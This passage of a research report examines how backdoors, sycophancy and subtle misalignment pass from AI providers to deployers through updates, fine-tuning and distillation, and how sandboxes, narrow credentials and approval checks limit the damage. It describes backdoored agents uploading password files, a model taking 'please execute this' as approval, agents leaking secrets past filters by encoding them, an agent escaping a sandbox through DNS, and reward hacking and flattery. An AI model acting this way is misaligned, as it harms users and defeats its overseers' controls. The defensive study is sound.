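Zhan and colleagues tried to remove the ordinary backdoor from their 7-billion-parameter model by continuing to train it on clean data. Another 3,100 updates on the same recordings lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on new recordings then lowered it to 2%, which suggests that variety in the data matters. But the new recordings were of sessions in which the agent had failed its task, and the researchers did not establish that the model stayed useful. They also did not report the same treatment for the strengthened backdoor.

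A more deliberate method adds a second backdoor to try to remove the first. The defender picks a trigger and a response, trains the model to give that response to the trigger, and then trains it not to. The defender can build the examples for both steps because it knows the second trigger. It hopes that the unknown backdoor will disappear along with the known one.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent to test whether backdoors survive fine-tuning. The triggers included particular cities, a range of internet addresses, several languages and a formal writing style. The harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money.

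Installing the known backdoor alone erased about 56% of the unknown ones. In 15 experiments the original backdoor survived intact, and in 10 it survived in part. In another 19 the original trigger still worked but now set off the action the defender had just taught the model. A defender who stopped there could have left the model responding to an unknown trigger with a new action.

Unlearning the known backdoor then removed nearly all the backdoors that had survived, though the result depended on the training method. In 22 runs, the researchers trained the agent to carry on with the user's task when it saw the known trigger, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of them. In 18 other runs, they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action, which worked in 14. Training the agent to carry on with the task lowered its performance on normal work by about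 four percentage points.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, installing a backdoor known to the defender erased only about 36% of the attacker's. Unlearning the known backdoor still brought 19 of 21 planted backdoors below a 5% success rate. In tests that instead assumed the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers, unlearning that backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

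Even a successful removal may not be complete. A backdoor that still works 4% of the time counts as removed under the 5% standard, but it has about a 34% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Huang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one cleaned model and found traces of the original trigger, although the agent no longer acted on it. Nobody knows whether later training could reconnect the trigger to a harmful action.

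The researchers could measure their success because they had planted the original backdoors. A business fine-tuning a supplied model could follow the same steps but couldn't check the result, and it might damage a model that had no backdoor. Scanning for unknown backdoors could help it decide whether to take those steps, but one detector that Boisvert and colleagues tried flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks.

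The treatment also requires the ability to train the model, so a deployer that calls a hosted model through an API must rely on the provider to apply it. The 115 experiments used ordinary backdoors, so it remains unclear how well the treatment would work against one that an attacker had strengthened to survive further training.

### How far the results apply to commercial models

Most of the experiments used models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters, and the largest had about 32 billion. Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion. Researchers choose small models because they may have to train dozens of them, but this leaves it uncertain whether a backdoor is more or less likely to survive fine-tuning in a larger model.

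Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoors survived more often in large models. But in the coding experiment, the 7-billion model kept the most of its ordinary backdoor and the 30-billion model kept the least. Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors equally well in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but that result doesn't show how well large models keep a backdoor.

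Commercial developers also vary widely in how much they train supplied models. Cursor estimates that its training of Composer 2 used roughly three times as much compute as training the Kimi base. That is much more training than in any of these experiments, and it might erase more of a backdoor. A small company that fine-tunes a model on 2,000 support chats is closer to the customer-service test, in which the backdoor remained almost fully effective.

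Artificial triggers add uncertainty in both directions. Researchers like to use a fixed comment or a strange string because they can be sure it never appears by accident. Real attackers would have to get such a string past any filters to the agent, which would also need permission to do the damage. Zhan and colleagues assumed the attacker knew both the type of work and the software around the model. The success rates don't reflect these conditions, which make an attack harder.

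Natural-looking triggers may be more effective than artificial ones, though. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, file paths worked far better as triggers than rare characters. Boisvert and colleagues found a similar gap with web agents. When 5% of the training data contained the backdoor, a trigger made of ordinary words succeeded 98.2% of the time, and a string of random codes 8.4%. Tests that use only strange strings could therefore underestimate the danger. Likewise, a removal method that works on a few known types of trigger may fail on one it wasn't tested on.

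There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a widely used language model with a deliberately planted backdoor of this kind. In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Wen and colleagues did not test any deployed commercial system, and Souly and colleagues noted that they had not demonstrated a complete attack that survives realistic later training. Hu and colleagues have since demonstrated such an attack in small models under laboratory conditions.

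The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the models in use are clean. Before later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary evaluations would not have revealed which was poisoned. An attacker who used a trigger against only a few valuable targets might also go undetected.

If somebody found such a backdoor and published its trigger, everyone who had fine-tuned the model could test their own version within minutes and train the behaviour out directly. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, unlearning a backdoor with a known trigger removed the harmful action completely in 37 of 40 runs and left the backdoor with a success rate of 1% to 2% in the other three.

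## Subtle misalignment passed on by updates, fine-tuning and distillation

Subtle misalignment, unlike a backdoor, needs neither attacker nor trigger, and it may appear only as a small shift across many ordinary answers.

Suppose an update makes a support chatbot promise undeserved refunds in 3% of chats instead of 2%. A company with 500 chats a day would get 15 bad promises instead of 10, which looks like an ordinary bad day. Across 1,000 companies of that size using the same model, that adds up to 5,000 extra bad promises a day. Because no particular input triggers the behavior, nobody can publish one for companies to test their own copies with.

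### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and combines the scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

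A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let the combined reward be

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on users' approval. Say a candid answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.1, the candid answer wins by 0.69 to 0.63. With w at 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.67, and training then makes flattery more probable. The scores are invented, but they show that a modest change in weighting can reverse which answer the training favours, even though both signals are reasonable.

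OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its automated tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had trained the model to improve, so it was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the user trial, and later called that the wrong decision.

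Users complained widely before the rollback, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

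The update was meant for ChatGPT, but some deployers probably received it too. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* notes that the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. Deployers using that name would have had little warning, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. They would have avoided the change by calling a fixed, dated version instead.

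### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Using a dated version did not protect customers from three faults at Anthropic a few months later, because the faults were in the software around the model. The model's weights had not changed, so the faults were not misalignment, but they also made ordinary answers slightly worse for many customers at once. They show how long such a decline can go unexplained.

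The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed its traffic then made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their later messages tended to go to the same one.

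On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers began to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and errors into code. At about the same time, new code exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's software into instructions for the chips. After the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one of the most probable tokens, but the fault sometimes removed the most probable one from the list. If that token had a probability of 90% and the second most probable had 6%, the chance of drawing the second would rise to 6 / (100 − 90), or 60%.

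*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains why Anthropic took so long to find the causes. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so customers' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). A coding agent that corrects its own faulty line still passes the test, but the customer waits longer and pays for more tokens.

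Users noticed the faults first, and in *Model output quality* (2025) Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the problems. The company has since made its evaluations more sensitive and begun running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, thought Anthropic should also have had more unit tests, which each check one small piece of code. But a simple unit test might have missed the compiler fault, because the error appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran around it.

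The faults' impact depended heavily on where a deployer bought the model. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and at most 0.0004% on Google's cloud, and the other two faults did not affect either platform. A company that could compare answers from two hosts might have discovered that the problem was with one of them.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 in the software that turns Claude into a coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected Claude Code, the office agent Cowork, and the Agent SDK, a kit other companies use to build agents. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and users disliked the result. The second had a fault that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour,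 so it no longer had a record of why it had made its edits. The third, an instruction to write shorter messages, made its coding worse. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one test.

Anthropic's staff could not easily reproduce the complaints. Many used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated display change hid the memory fault in most of their sessions. InfoQ (2026) reports that an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Few deployers keep such detailed records or have someone with the time to study them.

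| Change | Reached users | Days until the provider corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30, and longer on some platforms |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 8 |
| Most probable token dropped | 25–26 August 2025 | About 10 for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 34 |
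| Claude Code discarding its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 15 |
| Shorter messages in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 4 |

The provider could correct all of these centrally, usually without customers having to do anything. It cannot do the same for a tendency that a model picks up in training on a deployer's side, because it may never learn of the problem.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow fault

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained none of that behaviour.

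The researchers also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Those models seemed to behave normally, which suggested that the code itself mattered less than what it implied about the assistant. A malicious assistant would write harmful code that nobody requested, and the easiest way for a model to learn to reproduce such examples may be to become more malicious in general.

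A business is unlikely to fine-tune on thousands of deliberately insecure programs, but its data could include some bad examples by accident. Developers can limit the damage by diluting the bad examples with good ones, or by training the model on good examples afterwards. A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Developers hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well once the instruction is removed.

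Dubiński and colleagues found that all three methods can hide misalignment without removing it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The misaligned answers went beyond poisoned food, so the model had linked generally malicious behavior to the subject of the sea.

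The effect was much stronger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary chat data, then tested the models on eight general questions. For some tests they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary test | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with chat data | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
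| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with chat data | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, only insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% |

The evidence against later training on good examples as a fix is fairly weak. After that training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400 (eight questions, with 100 answers to each from each of three versions of the model). The original model gave none, but the later training had clearly removed most of the problem. Dilution did far worse, leaving a model that passed the usual test almost perfectly but gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of questions in a slightly different format.

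After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "malicious, evil assistant", harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out misalignment, though they had no such effect on the original model. In a different experiment, where the training data led a model to identify as Hitler, even an instruction that contradicted the inoculation prompt could bring the persona back.

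Two changes to the training reduced these effects. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced 21.6% misaligned answers if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both changes bring the experiment closer to the reinforcement learning that large developers use, so inoculation may work better in practice than in most of these experiments, although Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

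### What a deployer's tests would miss

A deployer evaluating a supplied model usually doesn't see its training data or the mistakes in it, so they can't know which contexts to test. General honesty tests don't help much. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions about common misconceptions, as long as the questions didn't mention the sea.

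The deployer's own product may supply the context that triggers the misalignment. A company that requires every answer to follow a code template could see bad behaviour that neither the provider nor most other customers can reproduce. All companies with a similar template might fail together, while a law firm using the same weights had no trouble. Testing with the product's real system prompt and output format would find more of these cases than a general benchmark.

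Agent builders have a further reason to test the whole product, because chat tests can miss misalignment that appears when a model acts as an agent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training based on chats removed the misalignment seen in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

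### How upstream choices limit a fine-tuner

Deployers can inherit a problem even when the developer meant well. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a base model's developer and the company that fine-tunes it have different ideas of fairness.

They used photographs of land birds and water birds, in which water birds more often appear in front of water. The models had to identify the type of bird, and a fair model was one that treated photographs with the two backgrounds equally. Hopkins and colleagues trained base models to minimise

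classification error + α × unfairness,

where a larger α puts more weight on fairness. They then fine-tuned the base models with their own choice of α, using three definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of positive predictions for both backgrounds. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

Fine-tuning could undo the base model's version of fairness, but doing so reduced accuracy. The more strongly the developer had enforced its version, the more accuracy a fine-tuner had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The definition used for the base model also affected the achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness more than the definition used in fine-tuning did.

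Their mathematical model suggests why. It treats a base model as a set of features φ₁, φ₂, …, which it combines with weights w₁, w₂, …, and it treats fine-tuning as replacing those weights with new ones:

base model: f(x) = Σ φᵢ(x) wᵢ

fine-tuned model: g(x) = Σ φᵢ(x) rᵢ

The fine-tuner can choose every weight rᵢ but cannot change the features. If the earlier training left out information the fine-tuner needs, no choice of weights will restore it. Fine-tuning a language model often changes its features too, so the limits may be looser there. Hopkins and colleagues tested small image classifiers, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for commercial language models. They also stress that fairness was only an example, and that a developer who ignores fairness is also making a choice with consequences.

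### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Deployers use distillation to build a cheaper model, the student, from the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that the student can pick up the teacher's misalignment even if the deployer removes harmful outputs before training. They called this effect subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a student, which started as a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on those lists. A control student learned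 from numbers produced by a teacher with no favourite animal. When they asked both students for their favourite, the first named the teacher's animal more often for most of the ten animals.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers. They also found that a teacher could pass on misalignment this way, which matters more to a business than a harmless preference for owls.

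Reading the data would not reveal the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those generated by the control. The classifier scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. In a simplified version of their argument, both models begin with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

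Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ_T,

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own J, and the product can be positive or negative. The argument guarantees only a direction, not a large effect, and it doesn't prove that models with different starting weights can never pass on a trait.

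### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Which deployers are exposed depends on whether misalignment can pass between models with different starting weights. The starting weights differ when a company trains an open-weight model on the outputs of Claude or GPT, but match when it trains one copy of an open-weight model on the outputs of another, fine-tuned copy. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in their tests with independently initialised models, but later studies have produced mixed results on whether that holds generally.

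Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for why a trait should stay within one model. They start from the teacher with a system prompt, whose weights have not changed at all. The prompt changes its activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing text. They averaged this change over many inputs:

v = average of (activations with "You love cats" − activations with a neutral prompt).

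Adding v, known as a steering vector, to the original model's activations largely reproduced the prompt's effect. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of its new preference for cats. When the researchers removed v from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost no preference for cats.

On this account, traits don't pass between different models because each represents "cat" by a different direction in its activations. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo. Steering a model with its own vector usually helped it predict numbers it had written with the same trait, but steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This evidence is indirect because they measured prediction and did not train a student on another model's outputs.

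Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did train a very large number of such students and found transfer between different models. They mostly used versions of Pythia, a small language model with 160 million parameters, that differed in starting weights or the order of training data. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

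| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 5,010 runs succeeded. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 586 successes, so the transfer is real. But it is usually tiny, since most runs failed and half of the successful ones raised the preference by less than one percentage point. A different base model makes a strong effect unlikely but does not rule it out, as the largest rise was 61 points.

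The two teams also disagree about which training methods produce subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues observed it only with low-rank training, which adjusts a model through small added matrices, and only with optimisers that adapt the size of each weight's update. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia while updating all the weights with the simplest optimiser. The difference may come from the models, since Blank's had 4 to 8 billion parameters and were already trained as chat assistants, while Tang's were small and had no such training.

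Tang's results suggest that a trait might pass between models partly through how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. Tang replaced those lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as before, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, when teacher and student were the same model, the random lists produced 40% to 92% of the effect. In OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%, so frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

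### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning also varies widely when teacher and student share a base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. They don't know why Ministral differs. In Qwen, number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him as favourite politician from about 0.06% to 78%. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the control to choose that animal. Lists of chess moves transmitted traits less effectively than number lists.

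The student may also pick up a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured 30 possible answers for each teacher and found that in 678 of 900 cases some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A company that tested the student only for a known fault in the teacher could therefore miss a related one.

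This fragility makes it hard to estimate the risk for a particular product. A deployer can't assume that distillation will pass on a trait, but it also can't rely on a clean result from another model or task. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found that after Qwen was trained on numbers from the animal-loving models, only about half of its replies to the question about animals were valid answers, down from 99%. A deployer would notice damage like that without knowing about the hidden preference.

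### Evidence from products in use

The sycophantic GPT-4o and Anthropic's faults reached real users, but the evidence on fine-tuning and distillation comes from experiments in which researchers chose the bad data or the teacher's trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on small, artificial datasets. Cloud and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 for their main subliminal learning experiments, while the follow-up studies used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. None of these studies followed a trait from a provider through a deployer's training and into a product.

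Anthropic has reported more serious misalignment in a released model, Claude Mythos 5. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the company examined the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown in one of them. Audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. Anthropic investigated the model's training but could not identify a single cause. It found that such reasoning had become less common across its models over time, which it tentatively attributed to better training environments. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

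Cases would be harder to find in products that other businesses build on a model. When GPT-4o changed, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and they knew which product they were using and could compare their experiences. The customers of a thousand support chatbots often don't know which model answers them. If each chatbot became slightly too agreeable in the same week, the complaints would go to a thousand different companies.

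## Limiting what a faulty model can reach

A deployer usually can't tell whether a supplied model has a backdoor or a subtle misalignment, but it can decide which files, networks and accounts the model's output can affect. Isolation means enforcing those limits in software the model doesn't control. The limits work the same way whether a harmful command comes from an attacker, a flaw in training or an ordinary mistake.

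In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for this approach in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He compared models to insiders with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or be compromised without being malicious. Companies already limit such people's privileges and log what they do. Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, keep the controls outside it, and make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. This advice suits Microsoft's business because it sells services that companies could use to follow it.

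Experiments support his point about keeping the controls outside the model. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and one model treated the words "please execute this" as approval. A file permission applies even when the model ignores its prompt.

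### What each limit does

Narrow credentials limit what a misused key can access. If a coding agent only needs to propose changes to one repository, its token should allow nothing else, unlike the owner's token in the October attack on LiteLLM. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. The thieves in the Dragos study tried some keys within hours, so a one-hour expiry might have made those keys useless by then, although an automated thief could act faster. Anthropic warns that relying on a narrow token assumes the model can't do much harm with it, and that this assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

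A sandbox runs an agent's commands in a closed-off environment, so a bad command can't damage the rest of the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the operating system enforces limits on the agent and every program it starts. The agent can change files only in its working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that checks each connection. Anthropic explains that both restrictions are necessary because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

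Restricting outbound connections to approved servers makes it harder to steal data or download malicious programs. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports that the network limits on Anthropic's hosted agents held up in testing, but someone has to switch them on because the default setting allows full internet access.

Separating untrusted text from the ability to act protects against instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files. A design called CaMeL does this with two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. If a web page contains an instruction to email customer data to a stranger, the second model may repeat the instruction, but it can't add an email to the plan.

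For irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or paying an invoice, the software can require a person's approval. The approval has to cover exactly what will run. Jing's first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get a harmless script approved, replace the file and run the replacement. Another version let agents reuse old approvals. Jing fixed both faults by making each approval valid only once and only for the file's exact contents. People who have to approve every command soon stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Asking only about irreversible actions keeps the requests rare enough to read.

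A company that runs agents for many customers also needs to keep the customers' sessions separate, so that a bad command in one session can't reach another customer's data. Anthropic's agent for Slack gets a new sandbox for each conversation thread, according to Anthropic's *Security and data*. The agent system in *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each sandbox its own random token for network access, so that one agent can't use another's connection. Separation can't remove a backdoor from a model that all the customers share, but an attacker has to trigger the backdoor separately in each customer's session.

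### A backdoored agent and a file of passwords

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent's model has a backdoor like the one in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. One of the project's files contains the trigger, a short comment. When the agent reads the comment, the model returns a tool call that uploads the project's password file to the attacker's server.

With full access, the agent's software runs the command with the developer's permissions, and the upload takes about a second. The attacker can then log in to the company's database and cloud account from another computer, so switching off the model no longer helps. The company has to change every password in the file and find out what the attacker did in the meantime. The same command could also have uploaded the developer's personal login keys or files from other projects.

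If the agent can connect only to approved servers, the upload to the attacker's server fails, but the agent has still read the passwords and may be able to send them out another way. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a similar case, in which a coding agent had to upload status reports and hidden instructions told it to include a secret from the project's settings file.

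With no network access, the agent leaked nothing in 14 attack runs, but it failed the 2 of 8 legitimate tasks that needed an upload. In a larger set, it failed 12 of 24 legitimate tasks. Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to the approved reporting service. All the legitimate tasks then succeeded, but the program checked each message's destination and not its contents, so the secret reached the service in 2 of 14 attack runs, and in 4 of 36 in the larger set.

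Checking the contents of messages helped only partly. A filter that blocked any complete line from the secrets file stopped the leaks in the small test. In the larger one, the agent twice sent the secret value without its label, and the filter let it through. In another experiment, the agent encoded the secret. A stricter rule that allowed only a few exact messages blocked the attacks but also rejected legitimate reports because of how they marked a line break. After Singh and Srinivasa changed the rule to allow such differences, both legitimate reports arrived and both attacks failed. These tests used one model, a few tasks and two runs of each, so they show that leaks can happen, but not how common they are.

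Data can also escape through a connection that nobody thought to restrict. Computers look up internet addresses through a system called DNS, and a program can hide data in the names it looks up, as SUNBURST did. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot this way. Network limits also don't prevent the agent from using the passwords on systems it is allowed to reach, for instance to delete records from the company's database. Anthropic notes that isolation does not change what the agent sends to the model. When the agent reads the password file, the file's contents still go to the model's host, where an intruder might copy them.

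In the third arrangement, the company keeps the network limits and also moves the passwords out of the agent's environment. A separate program holds them and adds the right one to each approved request after it leaves the sandbox. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the access token to set up the connection before the agent starts, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token. The backdoor still activates, but the agent has no password file to upload.

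Some harm is still possible, because the separate program adds the password to malicious requests as well as normal ones. If the agent is allowed to delete database records, the backdoor can make it do so without having access to the password. The agent might also send out the source code through an approved service. The company can limit this harm by narrowing the agent's permissions, for example by giving it a test database of invented records and letting it submit code only for review.

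Keeping secrets from an agent takes care. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents in restricted containers, but the test software left API keys from four companies where every agent could read them. In most business deployments, credentials pass through the agent, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*.

### Security gained and work lost

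Most evaluations of these designs use hidden instructions to attack a sound model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a situation closer to having a backdoored model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call directly, so the result didn't depend on whether the model could be tricked.

Muruaga's system checks each action against what the agent has already done in the session. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to send external email, but a rule can forbid it from doing one after the other. When an agent passes work to another agent, the system combines their permissions:

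S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Here R is the set of resources an agent may use, A its permitted actions, D the kinds of data it may handle, and X the forbidden combinations. The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both sets and every prohibition from either one, so its possible blast radius can't be larger than the first agent's.

The other designs in the table below place their limits at different points. Progent (2025) checks every tool call against written rules. Jing's system uses separate pieces of software to propose, approve and carry out an action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in groups of agents that give each other tasks. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary work a single CaMeL agent could still do. The figures for Progent and for CaMeL's original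 2025 test come from Singh and Srinivasa's review of earlier work.

| Design | Attack success, without and with the design | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original test | – | Tasks solved fell from 84% to 77% |
| CaMeL, tested by Luo and colleagues | – | Tasks solved fell from 87.2% to 37.9% |
| CaMeL in groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% and 0.2% | Fewer tasks solved, with smaller losses for the strongest models |
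| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% | Tasks solved fell from 79.4% to 76.3% |
| Muruaga's system, data theft | 75–100% and 0% | Tasks solved fell by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points |
| Jing's system | 98.3% and 7.7% | The system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks |

The tests used different attacks and models, so the table can't rank the designs. The two results for CaMeL's effect on legitimate work are also far apart. CaMeL solved none of the travel tasks in Luo and colleagues' tests, but they were presenting a rival defence and had less reason to tune it. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of the lost work to CaMeL's fixed plans. If a search result shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add one, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. A newer design, *Twin Agent* (2026), cut attack success to almost zero while completing slightly more tasks than the unprotected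 agent, so strong protection may not require losing much legitimate work.

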